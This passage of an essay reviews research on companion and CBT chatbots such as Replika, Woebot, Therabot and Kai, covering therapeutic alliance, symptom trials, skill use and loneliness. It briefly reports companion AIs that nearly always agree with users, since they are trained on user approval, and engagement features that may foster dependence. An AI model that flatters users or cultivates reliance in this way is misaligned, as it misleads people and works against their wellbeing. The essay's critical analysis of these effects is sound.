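Klochko writes that research has found "again and again" that Replika's users become more social and more confident. The manifesto supports this with two comments from users. In one, from a survey by Guingrich and Graziano, the user describes how good it feels to talk when "your fear of judgement is absolutely gone", but doesn't mention becoming more social. In the other, from a 2020 study by Ta and colleagues, the user says that Replika encouraged them to look for ways to engage with other people. This fits the claim, but it is one person's account. Guingrich and Graziano later ran a randomised trial that addresses the question much more directly.

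### A friend who is never tired

The most common worry is that a companion gives poor practice for human friendship. Jain (2026) argues in *Strengthening Bonds Or Selling Solitude?* that human relationships involve disagreement and compromise, while companion apps rarely challenge the user and seldom have needs of their own. Someone who gets used to that may come to find people exhausting. In KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)*, Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, also thinks chatbots that never push back are dangerous. Like Kuyda, he thinks AI should be judged by how well it improves people's lives.

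Some users have noticed that the companion rarely disagrees with them. One long-standing customer complained on the App Store page that it "agrees to all I say". The scripted confessions don't really answer this objection, because a character that asks for help at a convenient moment is very different from a friend who calls during dinner. Kuyda says that an AI should sometimes challenge its user, but a company that trains its AI on users' approval will find that hard, because people seldom upvote a reply that tells them they treated someone unfairly.

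Defenders reply that a safe place to speak can build the confidence to speak elsewhere. Kuyda has said so since Replika's launch in 2017, when she told Popsugar's *Meet Replika, the AI Bot That Wants to Be Your Best Friend* that the app was meant to make human contact less daunting, not replace it. She said she wasn't great at conversation and used Replika to sort out her thoughts before stressful situations. She sees the same idea in the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI that eventually leaves him. For her the important part is the end, when the AI has told him that now they know how to love, and he finally writes a heartfelt letter to his ex-wife and goes up to the roof with his neighbour. But he does these things only after the AI has left, whereas Replika is meant to be a permanent companion.

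The reply is plausible for some people. Someone who has never told anyone that they are gay, or that they are in debt, may find it easier to tell a friend once they have found the words. But the rehearsal doesn't include the risk of a bad reaction, which for many shy people is the whole difficulty. CBT therapists would expect the fear to shrink mainly when the person takes that risk and finds that the friend is kind, or that they can bear it if the friend isn't. The companion therefore helps only to the extent that the user goes on to talk to the friend, which is why the nudges matter. Without them, or if users ignore them, people may keep confiding only in the companion.

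Kuyda doesn't deny that this happens. When Rödder said that people will isolate themselves if AI replaces their friends, she said it wasn't good, "but it can be both". She had earlier compared the technology to a knife, which can be used to kill someone or make a salad. Rödder answered that children learn how to handle knives, but nobody learns how to handle AI companions. Kuyda accepted that the responsibility lies with the founders.

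It also matters who is using the app. The objection about practice has little force for the widower if he is 85, rarely leaves the house and has already had sixty years of practice. It is much stronger for a 24-year-old who has just moved to a city where they know nobody. Both could truthfully tell Replika that they have no one to talk to. But in the first year, the newcomer has to go to dull parties and send messages that may get no answer, and a warm conversation at home makes both easier to skip.

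## The case for combining a bond with skills

The 24-year-old newcomer wants someone to talk to on a Sunday evening and also needs a way to make themselves go to the next dull party. A third view is that one bot can be both friend and teacher, because people learn from helpers they trust. A child who likes her piano teacher will probably practise more, and she can still play after the lessons end.

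Alison Darcy held something like this view. In an article from JMIR Publications, a publisher of medical journals, she called the ability to bond with millions of people at once "the secret to unlocking the potential of digital therapeutics". This doesn't quite fit her comparison of Woebot to a tennis-ball machine, since a player doesn't need to feel liked by the machine.

### The working alliance

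The idea comes from research on the working alliance between human therapists and their clients. For example, a client who is afraid of phone calls might agree with their therapist on a goal, being able to ring the dentist, and a task, making a few easy practice calls first. The bond gets the client to make the first call with their heart pounding, because they trust the therapist who suggested it.

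*The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of nearly 300 psychotherapy studies, which found a correlation of 0.278 between the quality of the alliance and the success of treatment. Squaring that gives about 0.08, so alliance statistically accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in how well clients do. The link is modest but consistent. The correlation doesn't show which comes first, because clients who are getting better may warm to their therapist.

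A bond in this sense is narrower than friendship and only has to be strong enough for the client to do the work of therapy. A client who adores their therapist but never does the homework has a poor alliance despite the good bond.

Researchers often measure the alliance with a questionnaire of twelve statements, four each on goals, tasks and the bond. For the 2021 Woebot survey, Darcy and colleagues replaced the word "therapist" with "Woebot" and otherwise left the statements much as they were. Users gave "I believe Woebot likes me" an average of 3.89 out of 5, but Woebot was a decision tree and couldn't like anyone. Their ratings can only describe how the conversation felt, whereas a client who says the same of a therapist may be right. The statements about tasks transfer better, since a bot can give someone a new way of looking at a problem.

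### A bond within five days

Woebot showed new users these statements in the chat three to five days after they registered. Among the 36,070 who answered, the average score was 3.84 for the bond, 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks. Earlier studies had found bond scores of 4.0 in individual face-to-face CBT and 3.8 in group CBT, so Woebot's score was in the same range. The bond score barely varied with how depressed users were, and those with the worst depression scores still averaged 3.78.

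The comparison with human therapy is rough. The human figures came from other people, two to eight weeks into treatment, and Darcy and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. Anyone who had deleted Woebot by day three could not answer, and the many users who skipped the questions probably liked it less than those who answered. Woebot also asked the questions about itself, which probably made the answers more favorable.

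The timing fits the third view in one respect, because a bond can only lead users to practice if it forms first. But a high bond score on day four may reflect little more than a good first impression. Darcy and colleagues had no data on outcomes, and they did not report whether users with stronger bonds did more exercises.

Wysa's users gave similar answers. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, which Wysa employees co-wrote, reports an average bond score of 3.98 among 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Only 226 of them answered again three days later, and their scores had not changed significantly.

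### What helped students bond

Xu's own study gives a better idea of what these bonds were like. It followed 26 students in New Zealand, who each used Woebot for two weeks and Wysa for two, in random order. They took screenshots of moments that mattered to them and discussed these in weekly interviews. Both bots were still mostly scripted.

Eighteen students described a bond or a tentative "light bond", such as "a friend but not too close", with at least one of the bots. Full bonds were about equally common with Woebot and Wysa, but nearly all the light bonds were with Woebot. Woebot behaved like a coach, choosing the topic and offering ready-made answers, while Wysa mostly listened. Evidently, students could still grow fond of a bot that led them through lessons.

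Users wanted different things from the bots. Some felt trapped in Woebot's topics, while others were tired at night and glad to tap an answer instead of writing one. Many felt closer to a bot that remembered an earlier conversation or presented an exercise as something to work out together. The bond was also easy to break. One student told Wysa about a bad mood, hoping for comfort and some ideas, but got a list of hotlines. Another stopped feeling close to Wysa when reminded that its developer needed good app store ratings.

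Some of this supports the third view fairly directly. Students treated useful activities as part of the relationship, and when the advice was generic, some wondered why they shouldn't just use a general-purpose chatbot. They also disliked teaching without warmth. One student found Woebot comforting one day, but said that the next day "it just felt like it was teaching".

Another student said that after stopping, "I actually kind of missed it." The student had become mildly attached to a scripted bot after two weeks.

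Xu did not test whether the students who bonded felt better or practised more. All 26 students in the study were studying computer science or psychology. The study left out eight others who withdrew or did not complete a questionnaire, some of whom may have found the bots dull.

### Warmth and method in one app

In 2023 Woebot Health gave 160 adults either a scripted Woebot or a version with replies generated by a language model for two weeks. The average bond score at the end was 3.9 in both groups, even though Campellone and colleagues, who worked for the company, report that the generative version correctly understood users' problems 98% of the time and the scripted one 69%. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference in bond, and it did not measure symptoms. Still, it suggests that people can bond with a bot that misunderstands them fairly often.

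Therabot, built by a team at Dartmouth College, combines generated conversation with CBT. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the team wanted to combine proven techniques with the "nonspecific factors" that help in every kind of therapy, such as a good relationship. They contrasted this with companion chatbots, which can be very engaging but have not been trained to treat clinical symptoms or evaluated for that use.

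Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested Therabot with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group got daily prompts for four weeks, then kept access for another four weeks without prompts. Their scores on the 27-point depression questionnaire used in Woebot's first trial fell by 6.1 points in the first four weeks, compared with 2.6 on the waiting list. By week eight, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. The effect sizes at week four were large for both anxiety (0.84) and worries about weight (0.82).

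Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average 51% reduction in depression. That figure compares participants before and after using Therabot, and people on the waiting list improved by about half as many points without it.

Users sent Therabot 260 messages on average and rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that people treated it almost like a friend. But the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which offers neither a bond nor skills, so it can't show which of them helped. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal, notes that participants knew which group they were in and that around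 27% were having other treatment. Staff also read Therabot's messages after it sent them, and contacted users 15 times over safety and 13 times to correct something it had told them. The results therefore apply to Therabot with staff supervision, as tested by the team that made it.

Flourish is an app meant for people who aren't ill. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, talks it over, and suggests an activity, such as doing a breathing exercise or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call Sunnie a "coach and companion" in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. In a six-week study of 486 undergraduates at three American institutions, they gave the app to about half, and the rest had only the usual campus support.

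The gains were small. By week six the Flourish group reported more positive emotion, with an effect size of 0.33. Their loneliness fell from 5.6 to 5.1 on a scale from 3 to 9, while the other group's fell from 5.6 to 5.4. Resilience, the measure closest to capability, rose slightly with the app and dipped slightly without it. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly, perhaps because most of the students weren't very distressed to begin with. Most of the positive results only just passed the usual statistical threshold, so I expect some of them to shrink or vanish in a second trial.

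Cachia and colleagues did not measure the alliance, and they relied on students' own reports of their app use. Two of the six authors work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

### A test of the combined design

If a bond helps people learn, it should lead them to practise more, and matter less once they have. Suppose researchers gave two groups the same eight weeks of lessons, one from a warm bot and one from a plain bot, and then took both bots away. On the third view, the warm bot's group would do more exercises, including some away from the app, and would cope better at month six. Among people who had practised the same amount, how fond they had been of the bot should be only weakly related to how well they were coping by then.

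The other two views predict different results. If only skills matter, the two groups will end up coping about equally well, because warmth adds conversation but not practice. If people mainly need company, the warm group will feel better while they have the bot, even if they practise little, but will lose most of that benefit once they no longer have it.

None of these studies included such a test. Heinz and colleagues came close to part of it when they stopped the prompts after four weeks, but Therabot remained available.

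The nearest test of this combination is a trial of Kai, a bot that offers guided exercises from CBT and other therapies alongside open conversation. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues compared twelve weeks of Kai with group therapy and a waiting list among 995 distressed students in Israel. Anxiety fell a little with Kai and rose in both other groups. Students whose alliance scores were one standard deviation higher tended to be 0.31 standard deviations more engaged and to improve by 0.58 standard deviations more.

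That fits the third view, but it fits the companion view nearly as well. A second paper on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), measured engagement by the number of messages a student sent. This count doesn't distinguish practising a skill, such as testing a thought, from just chatting. The loneliest students wrote about twice as much as the least lonely, and lonelier students' anxiety also fell more. This may be because they practised more or because they were glad of the company.

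About 91% of Kai's users said they had learned new coping strategies, but so did 88% of the people in group therapy. Three months after the programme, Kai's users were still about two points less anxious than people on the waiting list, on a 21-point scale. This is encouraging, but over a third of the students had dropped out by then. An experiment that varied the bot's warmth and counted the exercises users completed would be needed to show what the bond contributed.

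### Staying long enough, or too long

A bond that keeps people practising may also keep them using an app after they could manage alone. A friendly message that brings back someone about to give up will work just as well on someone who no longer needs the help. Flourish's badges, streak counter and optional daily reminders encourage users who are ready to stop as much as those who need another week. In the Kai trial, 76% of Kai users wanted to carry on afterwards, compared with 58% of people in group therapy. Kai may have been more convenient, but some users may also have felt unable to do without it.

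People's reasons for using a bot also matter. One Woebot user, a 22-year-old bank technician named Brian Chandler, told JMIR Publications that he had been "looking for a companion to share my worries and anxieties". For someone like him, a warm skill-teaching bot could easily become a companion app that also offers exercises.

The reply to concerns about dependence is that most self-help programmes fail much earlier, because people stop using them. Fitzpatrick and colleagues said they built Woebot partly because people don't stick with online CBT, even though it works. Even in the Flourish trial, only 43% of students kept up the suggested two days a week throughout. People who quit after a few days don't become dependent, but they don't learn much either. If warmth keeps many of them going long enough to complete ten thought records, it could do more good than harm, even if a few stay too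 long.

I find this convincing for the first few weeks, but it doesn't justify making the bot more endearing in week ten to someone who is already doing well. A combined design could keep the friendly tone while withdrawing its help, as in the eight-week fade. In week two, the bot would ask how the message to Maya went. By week seven, it would congratulate the user on filling in a page of the notebook without opening the app.

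## Do people who use skill-teaching bots become more capable?

If the invented user with the notebook is doing well after the eight weeks, they may feel less anxious and know what mind reading is and why CBT therapists look out for it. They may also catch themselves doing it on the bus, unprompted, and ring their sister. Feeling better, knowing more and using the skill often go together, but they don't have to.

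Using the skill without the app is the closest of these to capability, but researchers have hardly ever measured it in chatbot users and have nearly always measured symptoms instead. Their trials give fairly good evidence that skill-teaching bots make people somewhat less depressed for a few weeks. Whether the bots make people more capable is mostly unknown, and the best clues come from online CBT courses without a chatbot.

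### Fewer symptoms

Woebot's first trial, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in 2017, found an effect size of 0.44 for depression after two weeks. Students knew whether they had been given the bot or a book, so those who expected the bot to help may have rated their symptoms as milder. The improvement was also uneven. Among Woebot users, answers to the question about being restless or slowed down changed by far the most. These users felt moderately less bad about themselves, but their answers about feeling down barely changed. With only 34 people using the bot, much of this may be noise.

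*The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, published in June 2026, pools 15 randomised trials with 1,737 participants, including three trials of Woebot and one of Wysa. Nearly all the bots selected prewritten replies, so the results may not hold for generative ones. Across the 13 trials included in the depression analysis, the average effect was 0.36 standard deviations in the bots' favour. That is about two points on the 27-point questionnaire if scores vary as widely as they did among Woebot's first students. The researchers cite an average effect of 0.79 for CBT in general.

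The evidence for anxiety is less clear. Twelve trials measured it, and their average effect was 0.18, which is small but unlikely to be chance. However, small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, which inflates the average of the published ones. The researchers checked for this by comparing the number of unusually bad and unusually good results, which should be about equal by chance. Two bad ones seemed to be missing. When the researchers added estimates for those two, the average fell to 0.12 and the range of plausible values included zero. A second test showed no sign of missing trials, so the true effect on anxiety is probably somewhere between nothing and small. The bots had no significant effect on stress even before any correction, but only three trials had measured it.

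The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the result on anxiety was weak because few of the bots taught exposure, a common part of CBT for anxiety in which people face what they fear in manageable steps. Only one of the 15 trials reported a bot that taught it, while 13 reported bots that taught people to question their thoughts. Someone who is afraid of phone calls can learn to question that fear, but they also need to practise making calls.

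Most of the trials were weak. Eight of the 15 met fewer than three of six standard quality criteria, and only one met all six. The better trials tended to find larger effects, which the researchers take as a sign that the real benefit may be larger than their average. That reading is generous, because the one trial that met every criterion tested XiaoE, a Chinese bot with an unusually large effect, and a single trial like that can skew a comparison among 13. The researchers had not registered their plan in advance, which left them freer to choose their comparisons after seeing the data. One of them is affiliated with Lingxin AI, a company in Beijing.

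A later trial had better results for anxiety. In *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, researchers assigned 105 people with persistent ringing in their ears to Woebot, a specialised bot called Tinnibot or a waiting list. Over eight weeks, the Woebot group's anxiety fell from 8.8 to 7.4 on a 21-point scale, and their depression fell from 10.0 to 8.1 on the 27-point scale. Both scores rose slightly in the waiting-list group. Woebot also reduced distress about tinnitus, but only Tinnibot, which added sound therapy and lessons about the condition, reduced it by a clinically meaningful amount.

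The researchers reported no conflicts of interest, but they did not register the trial in advance. Their closest measure of a skill was a questionnaire on mindfulness, or paying attention to the present moment, and the three groups did not clearly differ on it. They collected no usage records, so we don't know how many exercises each participant did.

Wysa has less evidence of this kind. In the only Wysa trial in the meta-analysis, MacNeill and colleagues compared four weeks of the bot with a waiting list among 76 Canadian patients, measuring depression, anxiety and stress. The studies that Wysa employees helped write examined coaching sessions and users' bond with the bot, but they don't show whether users can now cope with a bad night on their own.

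### Does explaining the problem help?

In the meta-analysis's depression trials, the five bots that offered psychoeducation had an average effect of 0.19, compared with 0.47 for the eight that didn't. This complicates the case for teaching. If people get better because a bot teaches them how their problem works and what helps, bots that explain more should do at least as well as those that explain less.

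The researchers suggest that lessons may take time away from practice. A user has perhaps ten minutes and limited patience, and a video about cognitive distortions uses time they could have spent questioning the thought about Maya. If this explanation is right, part of the teaching account would still hold, because most of the bots without psychoeducation still taught people to question their thoughts. It would mean that people learn these skills by practicing them, and that any lessons should be short.

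But psychoeducation may not explain the gap. Three of the five trials with it tested Woebot, so the comparison is partly between Woebot and other bots. Two of the eight bots without it, the Chinese bots XiaoE and XiaoNan, used voice or images as well as text, and those two averaged 0.82. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the other six averaged about 0.3, which is close enough to 0.19 that the difference could be chance.

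Even with XiaoE and XiaoNan included, the result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers compared the trials on 16 features, from the participants' age to whether the bot taught relaxation. With that many comparisons, we would expect about one to pass by chance even if none of the features mattered.

Settling the question would require giving two groups the same bot, with the lessons switched off for one group. How the lessons are taught may matter too. In Berg and colleagues' trial of an online CBT course for anxious teenagers, those whose material included learning aids improved slightly more in both knowledge and mental health than those given the plain version.

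### Knowing a skill and using it

Research on digital CBT more broadly also suggests that practice matters more than knowledge. *Skill Enactment and Knowledge Acquisition in Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Jackson, Calear and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 42 randomised trials with about 10,000 participants. Most of the programmes were online courses taken on a computer, and nearly half included some human guidance.

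Eight of the trials tracked how often people used CBT skills, such as planning activities or questioning a thought. In six of them, use rose more among people who took the programme than among those who didn't, typically by a good deal. Twelve trials checked whether people who used the skills more also had better mental health afterwards, and ten found at least some sign that they did. Four of these also tested whether greater use of skills could statistically account for the improvement. In three it could, and in the fourth this was true of skills for handling thoughts but not of skills for becoming more active.

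All six studies that tested knowledge of CBT found that it improved, though people usually got only one or two more answers right. Four studies checked whether people who learned more also improved more on the main measure of mental health, and none found that they did. Some participants may have known most of the material already. Multiple-choice questions also test whether people can recognise the right answer, whereas someone lying awake at 2 a.m. has to remember the technique unprompted.

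The review also gives reason for caution about judging a bot by how many exercises its users complete. Thought records are easy for software to count, but only one of six analyses linked the number completed to improvement. The number of exposures was linked to improvement in four of five analyses. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the exposure analyses came mostly from programmes for social anxiety, where exposure is especially important. Still, a person can fill in a thought record without believing what they write, whereas they have to make a phone call to log it truthfully as an exposure.

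Only one of the 42 trials, the 2017 Woebot trial, tested a chatbot. It qualified because Fitzpatrick and colleagues had asked students whether they had learned anything new, yes or no. All the Woebot users who answered said yes, but so did 77% of those with the book, and the two groups found what they had learned about equally relevant to everyday life. Twelve students named learning as the best thing about Woebot, but only two of them mentioned an insight about their thoughts, though the bot was designed largely to teach such insights.

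Chatbot researchers have done little to fill the gap since. Among the 15 trials in the 2026 meta-analysis, only one, a Japanese trial of a bot called SABORI, used a standard questionnaire about what people do, such as whether they keep active or avoid things. Another, of Help4Mood, asked about unhelpful beliefs. Capability also includes keeping up human relationships, but only a two-week Polish trial of Fido used a loneliness scale. Later trials haven't changed this much, although Flourish's researchers measured both loneliness and resilience and found small differences.

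In *Skill enactment and knowledge acquisition among community users*, Jackson, Batterham and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 Australians who had recently used CBT courses or apps. Most said they were actively applying what they had learned, though the number of techniques they used varied widely. They chose techniques that seemed to suit their own problems and kept those that worked. The main obstacles were lack of time, competing priorities and low motivation, which is a particular difficulty for people with depression. Most felt only modestly better, and they mainly credited their own efforts. These were keen users who had finished most or all of their programme, and many already knew a fair amount about mental health. People who are less committed and new to CBT would probably find the skills harder to apply.

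### After the programme ends

*The relationship between posttherapeutic Cognitive Behavior Therapy skills usage and follow‐up outcomes* (Eilert, Wogan and colleagues, 2022) looked at how often people were using CBT skills months after an eight-week online course through the NHS in England. The course had no chatbot, but a human supporter reviewed each person's work every week or so and sent encouragement. Some of the researchers worked for SilverCloud Health, the company behind the course.

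Four times over the following year, participants answered 12 questions about the past week, such as how often they had planned something pleasant to feel better or stopped themselves from thinking unhelpful thoughts. Among the 206 people analyzed, the average score barely changed, from 23.2 out of 48 at three months to 22.7 at twelve.

This is encouraging, because people often abandon new habits much sooner. But Eilert and colleagues did not ask these questions before the course or follow the control group, so the participants might have scored about 23 all along. Many people plan something enjoyable during a bad week without having heard of CBT. Participants could also still log in to the course, so the study doesn't quite show what they could do without it.

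People who used the skills more were less depressed and less anxious at the time. In the statistical model that fitted best, milder symptoms led to more use of skills, rather than the other way round. This is plausible, because planning something like a trip to the cinema is easier for someone who is less depressed. The effect could also run both ways, with symptoms prompting people to use a skill that then reduces the symptoms.

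If the skills protected people, those who used them often at one check should have had fewer symptoms at the next. This happened only once, for anxiety between three and six months. Frequent use at nine months was associated with more trouble in daily life at twelve. Three months may be too long a gap to detect a benefit, since a thought exercise that helps probably does so the same evening. Eilert and colleagues point to a study that questioned people in group CBT every day and found that using skills predicted later improvement.

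There is even less evidence for chatbots. The 2026 meta-analysis left follow-up results out of its averages because few trials had any, and those few measured them at different times. The benefit that lasted three months in the Kai trial was lower anxiety, which is again a symptom rather than a skill, and three months is a short time for problems that often return after a good year.

### Confidence, and a harder comparison

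Some researchers measure self-efficacy, which here means how confident people are that they can manage their own mental health. This is closer to capability than a symptom score is, because someone who expects to cope with a bad week is more likely to try. It still isn't the same as skill, since people can be confident about things they do badly.

Nicol, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety*, tested a version of Woebot for teenagers on 17 patients aged 13 to 17. After four weeks, the ten with the app averaged 38.7 out of 60 for confidence, and the seven on a waiting list averaged 31.7, an effect size of 0.71. But half of that seven-point gap was there at the start, when the averages were 32.4 and 28.9, and with so few people the true difference could easily be zero. Most of the teenagers' treatment plans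 also included counselling, and about two-thirds included an antidepressant.

Nicol and colleagues also interviewed 13 doctors who treat children and teenagers. The doctors liked the idea of an app that could help patients while they waited for therapy, but some worried that relying on it might make teenagers less confident about seeking help from people. The pilot was too small to test that, and its confidence questionnaire covered managing stress, depression and anxiety, but not asking for help.

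Comparing a bot with a waiting list shows only whether using it is better than waiting for treatment. Comparing it with a clinician-led CBT group would be a harder and more useful test, because group members learn much the same skills and practise them in front of other people. If the bot taught those skills as well as the group did, that would be a strong point in its favour, given how long people wait for a place in a group. The Kai trial included group therapy, but Shoshani and colleagues relied on participants' own reports that they had learned new coping strategies and did not test whether they could use them.

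Such comparisons are rare among young people who are already in treatment. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found ten studies of chatbots for this group, only three of them randomised trials. One was Woebot's first trial, and another, by Robinson and colleagues, tested a CBT chatbot at an outpatient clinic for adolescents. All three trials pointed to possible reductions in depression. Most of the ten studies mainly examined whether young people liked the bot and could use it, and eight of the ten found that they did.

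### Dropping out and graduating

The teenagers in Nicol and colleagues' pilot used Woebot on an average of six days in four weeks and completed about 14 short lessons each. They may have lost interest, or this may have been all they needed.

Usage logs can't show whether people become more capable, because they record only what happens in the app. Two users could have identical logs if each did the thought exercise twelve times in three weeks and then never opened the app again. One may have found the exercise repetitive and gone back to lying awake, while the other may now do it in their head on the way to work.

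Stopping early is very common. Jackson and colleagues cite a review of self-guided programmes for depression, in which more than 80% of trial participants did not complete every module and only about 40% completed half of them. Researchers usually treat this as failure, but some people, called "e-attainers", stop because they already feel better. Some of Woebot's "efficient engagers", who used the app least and improved more than typical users, may have been e-attainers. Nobody knows how common e-attainers are, so a company with a high dropout rate can't simply claim that the people who quit had already improved.

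Logs also don't record skills that people use outside the programme. As Jackson and colleagues point out, someone who has learned to schedule pleasant activities may well put them in their ordinary calendar instead of the programme's planner. This is the best possible outcome for a bot designed to become unnecessary, but the log shows only that the user has stopped doing the exercises.

To find out whether people stopped because they no longer needed the app, researchers have to contact them afterward. The simplest step is to ask why they left, although some will say they no longer needed it just to be polite. Researchers can also ask about symptoms, because someone who left and feels worse probably still needed help. But someone who feels better may have recovered for other reasons, so researchers also need to ask about skills. They could start with the 12-question form that Eilert and colleagues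 used. It avoids technical language, so people who never had the bot can fill it in too, and one part covers social contact.

A questionnaire about the past week still relies on memory and on people's willingness to admit that they haven't practised. Researchers can get a more accurate record by messaging people at random moments to ask whether anything upsetting has happened in the past few hours and what they did about it. They can also check how well people use a skill, but 28 of the 29 trials in the review that measured skill use recorded only how often or for how long people practised. To assess quality, a therapist who didn't know which group a person was in could read how they had worked through a described situation and rate whether they had weighed the evidence or just told themselves to cheer up.

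People who have stopped using an app are the hardest to reach. In Eilert and colleagues' study, about 30% of the answers about skills were missing across the year. If people who are doing badly are less likely to reply, a survey of former users will overstate how common graduation is. Researchers therefore need to try equally hard to reach everyone, including people who opened the bot only once.

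They also need a control group, because some people pick up good habits without a bot. Suppose that 100 people get a bot for eight weeks and another 100 get a book. Six months later, 45 of the people who had the bot are well and using the skills on their own, compared with 30 of those who had the book. The bot has helped about 15 more people reach that point than the book would have, though nobody can tell which 15.

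Much of this would be cheap. Fitzpatrick and colleagues offered their students $10 for each set of questionnaires, so surveying all 70 again after six months would have cost at most $700 in payments.

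## What happens to people who use companion apps?

Companion apps don't teach techniques, so researchers mostly ask whether users become less lonely. Some also ask whether users spend more or less time with other people. Of the things capability covers, time with other people is probably the one a companion app is most likely to change, for better or worse.

People usually feel slightly less lonely right after talking to a companion chatbot. It is much less certain whether they are less lonely weeks later. One trial, with very lonely students, found a benefit that was still there after five months. Two others found none, and another, very large trial found that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. In all these trials, researchers told people to talk to a chatbot, whereas most of Replika's users sought one out.

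### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the trial closest to ordinary use of Replika. The researchers recruited 183 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and assigned them either to chat with Replika about whatever they liked or to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and sent in screenshots as proof. Word games are a sensible comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone every day but don't offer company.

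Among the 155 people who finished the trial, Replika made no detectable difference to loneliness or to social health, which was measured by a questionnaire that covers things like satisfaction with friendships and having support in a crisis. But each group had fewer than 80 people, so by a rough calculation the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger, which is about the size of Woebot's effect on depression in its first trial. The Replika trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

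The groups did differ in how much they wanted to connect. On day 7, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group averaged 1.46. The gap was about the same on day 14, but by day 21 there was no significant difference. Guingrich and Graziano describe the earlier difference as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the three questions were about whether participants wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now". Replika users might have scored higher because a pleasant chat had made them feel sociable, or because it had reminded them that they were alone. Either way, the desire was weak, since a score of 2 means "a little".

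The more humanlike people thought Replika was, the more they said it had helped their social lives and their relationships with family and friends. By the last day this correlation was 0.71, which is very strong for a study of this kind. Yet seeing Replika as humanlike had no significant link with scores on the social health questionnaire. The benefit may have been too specific for a general questionnaire to pick up, or some people may just give generous ratings. On day 7, people who attributed more of a mind to the word games also tended to say the games had helped their relationships, though that link was weaker and later faded. Families can share a word game by comparing scores, but they don't need to think the game is conscious to do so.

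People who most wanted company on the first day were the most inclined to see Replika as humanlike. Loneliness on the first day made no difference. The 31 more vulnerable Replika users, who had poorer mental health, lower self-esteem and more loneliness, did not report larger effects on their relationships than the other 47.

Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Forty of the word-game players had continued after the payments stopped, compared with 14 of the Replika users, and only six of those 14 were still using the app. This is good evidence against the claim that Replika hooks nearly everyone who tries it. It is weaker evidence about people who download the app because they want a companion. A minority of users can also find it very hard to stop using a product that most people give up easily.

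### Five months with a plan

A trial by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo had a much better result for Replika, as Hedrih (2025) describes in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. They randomly assigned 120 severely lonely college students in China to either use Replika regularly or receive standard psychological support. After one, three and five months, the Replika group was less lonely and less socially anxious than the other group. It also scored higher on resilience and on social self-efficacy, or confidence in dealing with other people.

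Social self-efficacy is closer to capability than anything else these trials measured. If the result holds up, it supports Kuyda's idea that people who feel accepted become bolder. But the students in Lu and Guo's trial followed a detailed plan for using Replika, in which they regularly told it how they were feeling, had deep conversations about their experiences and completed psychological assessments in the app. They also used it for help with academic work. Much of this resembles Woebot's mood tracking and check-ins more than casual conversation.

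The trial may therefore show the effect of adding structure to a companion app. Guingrich and Graziano gave their participants the app without a plan and found no benefit. That fits this explanation, but their participants were also older and had not been chosen for being lonely. Testing it properly would take at least two more groups of equally lonely students, one using Replika without the plan and the other following the plan with a notebook instead of the app.

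Students in the comparison group attended mental health education events and could use counselling rooms and online counselling, and the researchers encouraged teachers to talk to them more. This makes for a better comparison than a waiting list. But severely lonely, socially anxious students may be especially unlikely to visit a counselling room. If many of them stayed away, the trial compared regular contact with a chatbot against rather little contact with anyone.

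Hedrih adds that students who realised which group was meant to improve may have given the answers they thought were expected. The measurements were also taken while the programme was still running, so they can't show whether the students kept their new confidence without Replika.

A Korean study had a similar result, but it is weaker evidence because it was quasi-experimental, meaning that it lacked random assignment. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, studied a social chatbot called Iruda 2.0. UNIST, the research team's university, says that 176 participants used the chatbot more than three times a week for four weeks, and that it was effective against both loneliness and social anxiety.

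### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) looked at a much shorter period in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes chatting with a companion bot, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The bot was an upbeat character called Jessie that the researchers had built themselves.

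Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale among participants who talked to the bot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. Both effects are small, about 0.25 standard deviations. People who sat alone doing nothing became lonelier. Participants expected to feel lonelier after talking to the bot than they actually did, so some people who would enjoy a companion may never try one.

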